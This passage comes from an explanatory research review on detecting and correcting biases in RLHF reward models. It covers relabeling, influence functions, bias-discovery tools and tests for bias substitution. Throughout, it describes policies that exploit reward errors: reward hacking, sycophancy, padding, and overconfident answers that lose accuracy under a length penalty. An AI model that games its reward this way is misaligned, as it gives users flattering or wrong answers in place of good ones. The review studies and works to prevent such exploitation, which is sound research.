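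If both the gold and the cheap labels come from the current policy's answers, the correction is unbiased for that policy. Optimization makes the errors it exploits common, so they are easy to sample. Of 400 new gold-labeled answers, about 275 would now contain the reassuring phrase, so the correction would almost certainly account for its effect. However, gold labels reveal an error only after the policy has begun to exploit it, and the policy may exploit another after the next round of training.

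Redrawing is expensive. Ten rounds of 400 labels cost $40,000 at $10 a label, which is a low price for a gold label from a person, and training has to wait for the annotators each round. Redrawing costs far less when a program can verify the answers, as in the GRPO experiment, which used gold labels on the current policy's answers at every step.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of redrawing in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labelers, supplying preferences on 1,000 prompts per round. Much smaller reward models learned from these preferences and were used to train a 410-million-parameter policy. After one round, strong optimization drove the true score below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the policy moved far from the starting model, provided that each round of training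 restarted from that model.

Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model four times as much data. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the one from the first round, so labels on newer answers helped even without more data. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and every version still overoptimized slightly. Policies that continued from the previous round instead of starting again often failed to recover from early mistakes.

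In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labeled pairs. Their 9-billion-parameter policy needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. By extending the fitted curves well beyond their data, they project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels. Part of the measured reduction came from a rule that picks the two answers whose comparison is most uncertain. Pairs picked this way are not a random sample of the policy's answers, so they can't serve as the gold set in a simple prediction-powered correction.

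Both studies simulated the labels with a reward model and treated its preferences as the truth. They show that newer labels help a reward model stay accurate as the policy changes, but they can't show that newer labels remove a labeler's bias. If the people who label each round prefer long answers, new labels will teach the policy that preference more efficiently. Removing the bias requires labels that are gold as well as new, and neither study tested that with people.

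### Tracing bias to individual labels

Prediction-powered methods correct a total without showing which labels are wrong. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used a small trusted set to find them. An influence function estimates how the reward model's loss on the trusted set would change if one training label had slightly more weight:

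influence of label i = −∇L(trusted set) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient from that label, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how the parameters jointly affect that loss. A positive value means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted set.

Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers. Influence scores separated the flipped labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.80. When 4.17% of labels were flipped to favor sycophantic answers, the AUC was 0.711. Other ways of scoring suspicious labels reached an AUC of about 0.6.

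They also tried the method on the original labels. People reviewed the 100 labels that seemed most harmful and judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The method can therefore help decide which labels to check when the budget is limited, but 38 of the 100 suspicious labels were correct, and flipping all 100 automatically would make those 38 wrong.

This method still requires someone to name the bias first. To find length bias, the researchers built a trusted set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and short. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective. As few as 50 examples could be enough. A general set that wasn't selected for the bias did worse, and one from another dataset lowered the AUC for length to 0.620. A trusted set in which short answers always win will also make some correct preferences for long answers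 look harmful.

Another experiment used a trusted set that wasn't built around one bias. A simulated expert labeled 432 pairs, and a simulated novice with different priorities labeled 8,218. Influence scores helped the novice adjust its weights for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and its agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. The adjustment could change only these four weights, so it couldn't have corrected a preference for confident tone.

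## How can unnamed biases be found, and a correction tested?

Several research groups have built tools that search for biases nobody has named. Finding candidate biases is now fairly easy, but confirming that they are biases is harder, because a feature can predict labelers' choices without influencing them, or influence them because it makes answers better.

### Learning features from labelers' choices

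Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features without choosing them in advance. They turn the two answers in each pair into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and take the difference. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features at a time, breaks these differences down into features that people can describe. A logistic regression then estimates how strongly each feature predicts the labelers' choices.

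The features also show which biases a dataset can measure. If the two answers in every pair match in tone, the labelers' choices can't show whether they prefer a confident tone.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the method, reports that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal across six datasets. But the preferences vary between datasets. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users like informal answers and jokes, while the annotators of Anthropic's preference data and the PRISM dataset dislike them.

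They also found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. The regression alone could not have justified the new labels, because it shows only that refusals lose votes, and refusals to answer harmless questions should lose. Relabeling required a separate judgment of which winning answers were harmful, and that judgment served as a gold label.

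This method finds features that predict labels. To see which of them also predict errors, a developer could regress the labelers' errors on those features, using a sample with gold labels. Testing many features makes false discoveries likely, since about five of every 100 irrelevant features will look significant at the usual 5% level. The developer should therefore confirm any finding on gold labels held back for that purpose.

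### Explaining a reward and testing the explanation

A language model can also guess at biases directly. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one propose possible biases in a reward model and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favored answers with hallucinated content or with redundant spacing, a feature few developers would have thought to include in a regression.

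*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another, and tested the explanations by editing the answers.

1. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers, knows which one scored higher, and names behaviors that might account for the gap.
2. Another language model adds one of these behaviors to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
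3. The reward model scores both edited answers. If the explanation is right, adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.
4. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests over ones that didn't.

He and colleagues then asked for three explanations of each of 300 new pairs. Depending on the reward model and the explainer, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, which had no such training. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations failed at least one test, so plausibility alone does not justify adding a feature to a correction.

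A successful edit shows that a behavior raises the score, but not that the higher score is a mistake. In one published example, the user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One answer works through the problem step by step and arrives at 24. The other just states that v is 4. The reward model gave the worked answer 4.8 and the bare one 2.4. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the explanation from the worked answer lowered its score by 3.6. Correct steps would have deserved some credit, but these don't seem to, since both answers are wrong. One has to solve the equation to know that.

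To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model. After testing and grouping the explanations, they arrived at six potential biases:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own context back
- covering more than the user asked about
- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

GPT-5.5 grouped the candidate biases and filtered out those that seemed related to real quality, without gold labels. This is weak evidence that statements of uncertainty are a bias. The edited answer in the example claims "roughly 80–90% confidence" without support, but a well-founded statement of uncertainty is useful to the reader.

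He and colleagues then used such mechanisms to retrain three reward models. They added a suspect behavior to answers that people had rejected, discarded cases where this made the rejected answer as good as the preferred one, and trained the model to keep ranking the preferred answer higher. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench measures general judging ability.

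| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original / ordinary data / targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: original / ordinary data / targeted data | JudgeBench: original / ordinary data / targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

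Ordinary data produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for all three reward models. The targeted data made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, except for the newer Skywork model, which had less room to improve. With the targeted data, Skywork's score on RewardHackBench's sycophancy questions fell from 79.5 to 77.1, while its overall score rose.

### Searching for shortcuts with executable rules

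*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts in text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, written as short true-or-false tests in code, such as whether a text exceeds a certain length. The program removes duplicates and faulty code, then checks which patterns are associated with a label. It limits the expected share of false discoveries and requires each association to appear again in data it had set aside.

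The next stage tests whether a trained classifier uses the pattern. A language model edits the pattern out of a text while keeping the meaning, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's prediction then shifts away from the label associated with the pattern, the pattern counts as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had preserved the correct label.

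This stage matters because a pattern can be strongly associated with a label without the model relying on it. In one test, two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of the ten patterns the search selected, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Having "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten, yet neither model relied on this pattern. For film and sentiment reviews, the search found words with strong associations, but the edits showed no reliance on any of the 13 that had enough examples to test. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because reviews use such words to express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect.

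The search also identified length and formatting in RewardBench 2, although neither was specified in advance. In the part that tests whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned structure rather than particular words, and length and formatting were mostly associated with rejected answers. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factual questions, and an instructive opening phrase predicted it in the math questions. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns held up.

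Ravuru and Srivastava present these as known reward-model biases, but they ran only the search and the statistical checks on RewardBench 2, without using a reward model. The results therefore show what predicts the benchmark's labels, not what causes a reward model's errors. Some of the patterns may reflect correct labels. Apologetic refusals were the strongest predictor in the safety questions, with an odds ratio of 161, and refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. The patterns are still useful as a warning about the benchmark, since a reward model that simply penalizes long answers could do well on the questions about staying on topic.

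The code can't express every kind of bias. It can count words such as "definitely", but a calm statement that water boils at 85 °C on Everest sounds confident without them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the search misses shortcuts that depend on meaning, topic or style.

### Separating deserved from undeserved credit

Edits and gold labels answer different questions, and a developer can combine them. With s and g again as the labeler's score and the gold label, the part of a feature's effect that is an error equals

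[s(with feature) − s(without feature)] − [g(with feature) − g(without feature)]

Suppose adding three headings to the short answer about Everest raises a labeler's score by 0.6, while an expert who compares the two versions finds the headings worth 0.1. The undeserved bonus is 0.5. Editing a single answer matters because answers with headings may also differ in length or tone, and we could mistake the effects of those differences for an effect of the headings. We also need the expert's judgment to avoid counting the whole 0.6 as bias.

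Each edited pair needs two gold labels, though experts can often judge the difference quickly because the versions are otherwise the same. The edits must also change only the property being tested, but Ravuru and Srivastava warn that an edit can't hold every other property fixed. When several patterns occur together, the researchers usually remove them all at once, so the measured effect can exceed that of any one pattern.

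### Building the reward from listed criteria

Another strategy is to decide first what the reward should depend on. *From Constitutions to Control* starts from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the document into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. A language model scores each answer on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The reward therefore can't reflect a preference that no combination of the criteria can express.

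The researchers obtained the weights by having three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) rank answers according to the constitution, then fitting a separate set of weights to each model's rankings. They used 89 criteria, mostly those on which the answers differed enough to be informative.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rankings had evidently introduced a preference for agreeing with the user into a reward meant to prevent it. In an ordinary reward model, this preference would be spread over billions of parameters, but here it is visible in the list of weights.

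The researchers corrected the weight by hand. They asked each model to rate a text on a five-point scale after the user claimed to like or dislike it, and measured the difference between the "like" and "dislike" ratings. Stronger penalties for sycophancy made this difference much smaller in all three models, even for kinds of text left out of the training. Some of the difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores contain errors, so a sycophantic answer can get a low score.

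They also propose constraining the signs of the weights as a more general safeguard. Desirable behaviors can't have a negative weight, and undesirable ones can't have a positive weight. The labelers' rankings then determine how much each criterion matters, but not whether it counts for or against a response. Results with this constraint were similar.

A sign constraint doesn't stop a weight from being too large. If labelers overvalue detail, a criterion for thoroughness can get twice the weight it deserves and still satisfy the constraint. A language model also assigns the scores on the criteria, and it may score longer answers as more thorough or clearer than they are. Length would then affect the reward through criteria that don't mention it. Gold labels, which the researchers didn't use to fit the weights, could reveal both problems.

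The list did keep out one bias that its criteria could not represent. The researchers altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as the share of altered labels grew, while policies trained with the listed criteria hardly changed, even without the sign constraint. One criterion measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but none measures which of them benefits, so the reward could hardly learn the stereotype.

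*From Constitutions to Control* warns that a policy may exploit any behavior missing from the list of criteria. Its experiments put limited pressure on the reward because they trained on the best answer from a fixed collection, without letting the policy generate new answers to raise its score.

### Comparing two optimized policies

The fixed set of answers on which a developer fits or checks a correction can't show whether the correction succeeded, went too far or replaced one bias with another, because a policy optimized against the corrected reward may write different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that examining the policies trained on the rewards can distinguish these outcomes.

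The test starts with two copies of the same policy. A developer optimizes one against the original reward and the other against the corrected reward, with the same KL penalty. Call the resulting policies π and π′. The developer then measures two kinds of change:

ΔJ = average true quality of π′'s answers − average true quality of π's answers

Δⱼ = average of undesirable feature j in π′'s answers − its average in π's answers

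The second measurement covers a panel of undesirable features that the correction did not target. If none of them changed, a rise in quality means the correction succeeded, and a fall means it overcorrected. If any of them changed and quality did not rise, the result counts as bias substitution. If any of them changed but quality rose, the result is not a clean success.

The proof of this sufficiency theorem is short because the outcomes are defined by ΔJ and Δⱼ, which are both averages over the two policies' answers. Applying the theorem requires gold labels on new answers from both policies. With 400 verified answers from each and an accuracy near 50%, a difference must be about seven percentage points or more to distinguish it clearly from chance. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also give a version of the test that counts changes smaller than the measurement error as zero.

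They applied the test to a length penalty. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO and a Skywork reward model, subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and did four runs for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC for telling right from wrong answers by stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
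| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy's answers also became more confident and much less accurate. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. This doesn't show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may have left out something that helped the policy get the facts right, which would make part of the loss an overcorrection. Because both changes occurred, the result still counts as harmful substitution under the test's definitions.

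Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. A developer who had checked only length, sycophancy and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

### What should a report on a correction include?

Lamparth and colleagues turn the theorem into a checklist for anyone who claims to have corrected a bias in a reward:

- Optimize against the corrected reward, by best-of-n selection or a short training run, and report the changes in true quality and in the untargeted features.
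- Include at least length, confidence and sycophancy among the features measured.
- Report the overall scale of the rewards before and after the correction, because smaller rewards act like a stronger KL penalty.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. Also test a version of the correction that ignores constants added to all scores for a prompt.

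Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none that reported enough to pass. Twelve showed better quality in the optimized policy's answers but didn't report how a stated set of other features had changed, and none measured the policy's confidence. The reward models that He and colleagues retrained would fall short too, since the researchers evaluated them on fixed benchmarks and didn't train a policy.

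Length, confidence and sycophancy are on the list because they tend to be correlated. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty would slightly favor these answers. Similar measurements could help a developer choose further features for the panel, starting with those that vary most with the feature being corrected.

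### What the panel misses

Passing the test shows only that the features on the panel did not change. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing the result as "no substitution within the measured panel". Wang and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model favored redundant spacing. If a length penalty led a policy to fill its answers with such spacing, a panel of length, confidence and sycophancy might not detect it.

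Averages can hide changes even in the features that are on the panel. For example, if a policy is right half of the time, it could become more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right by the same amount, and its average confidence would stay the same. The AUC used in the length-penalty experiment would reveal this change.

Gold labels reduce the risk from both gaps. If experts find the new policy's answers clearly better, any harm from an unmeasured feature has not yet cancelled the gain.

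A developer could also run the discovery tools on answers from the two policies, labeling each answer with the policy that produced it instead of a labeler's preference. The tools would then search for differences between the two policies' answers. This would need no gold labels at first, so it could cover many thousands of answers, and experts would then judge only the differences found. It would still miss any change the tool can't represent. For example, UNMASK's rules could detect redundant spacing, but probably not a new tendency to state false boiling points calmly.
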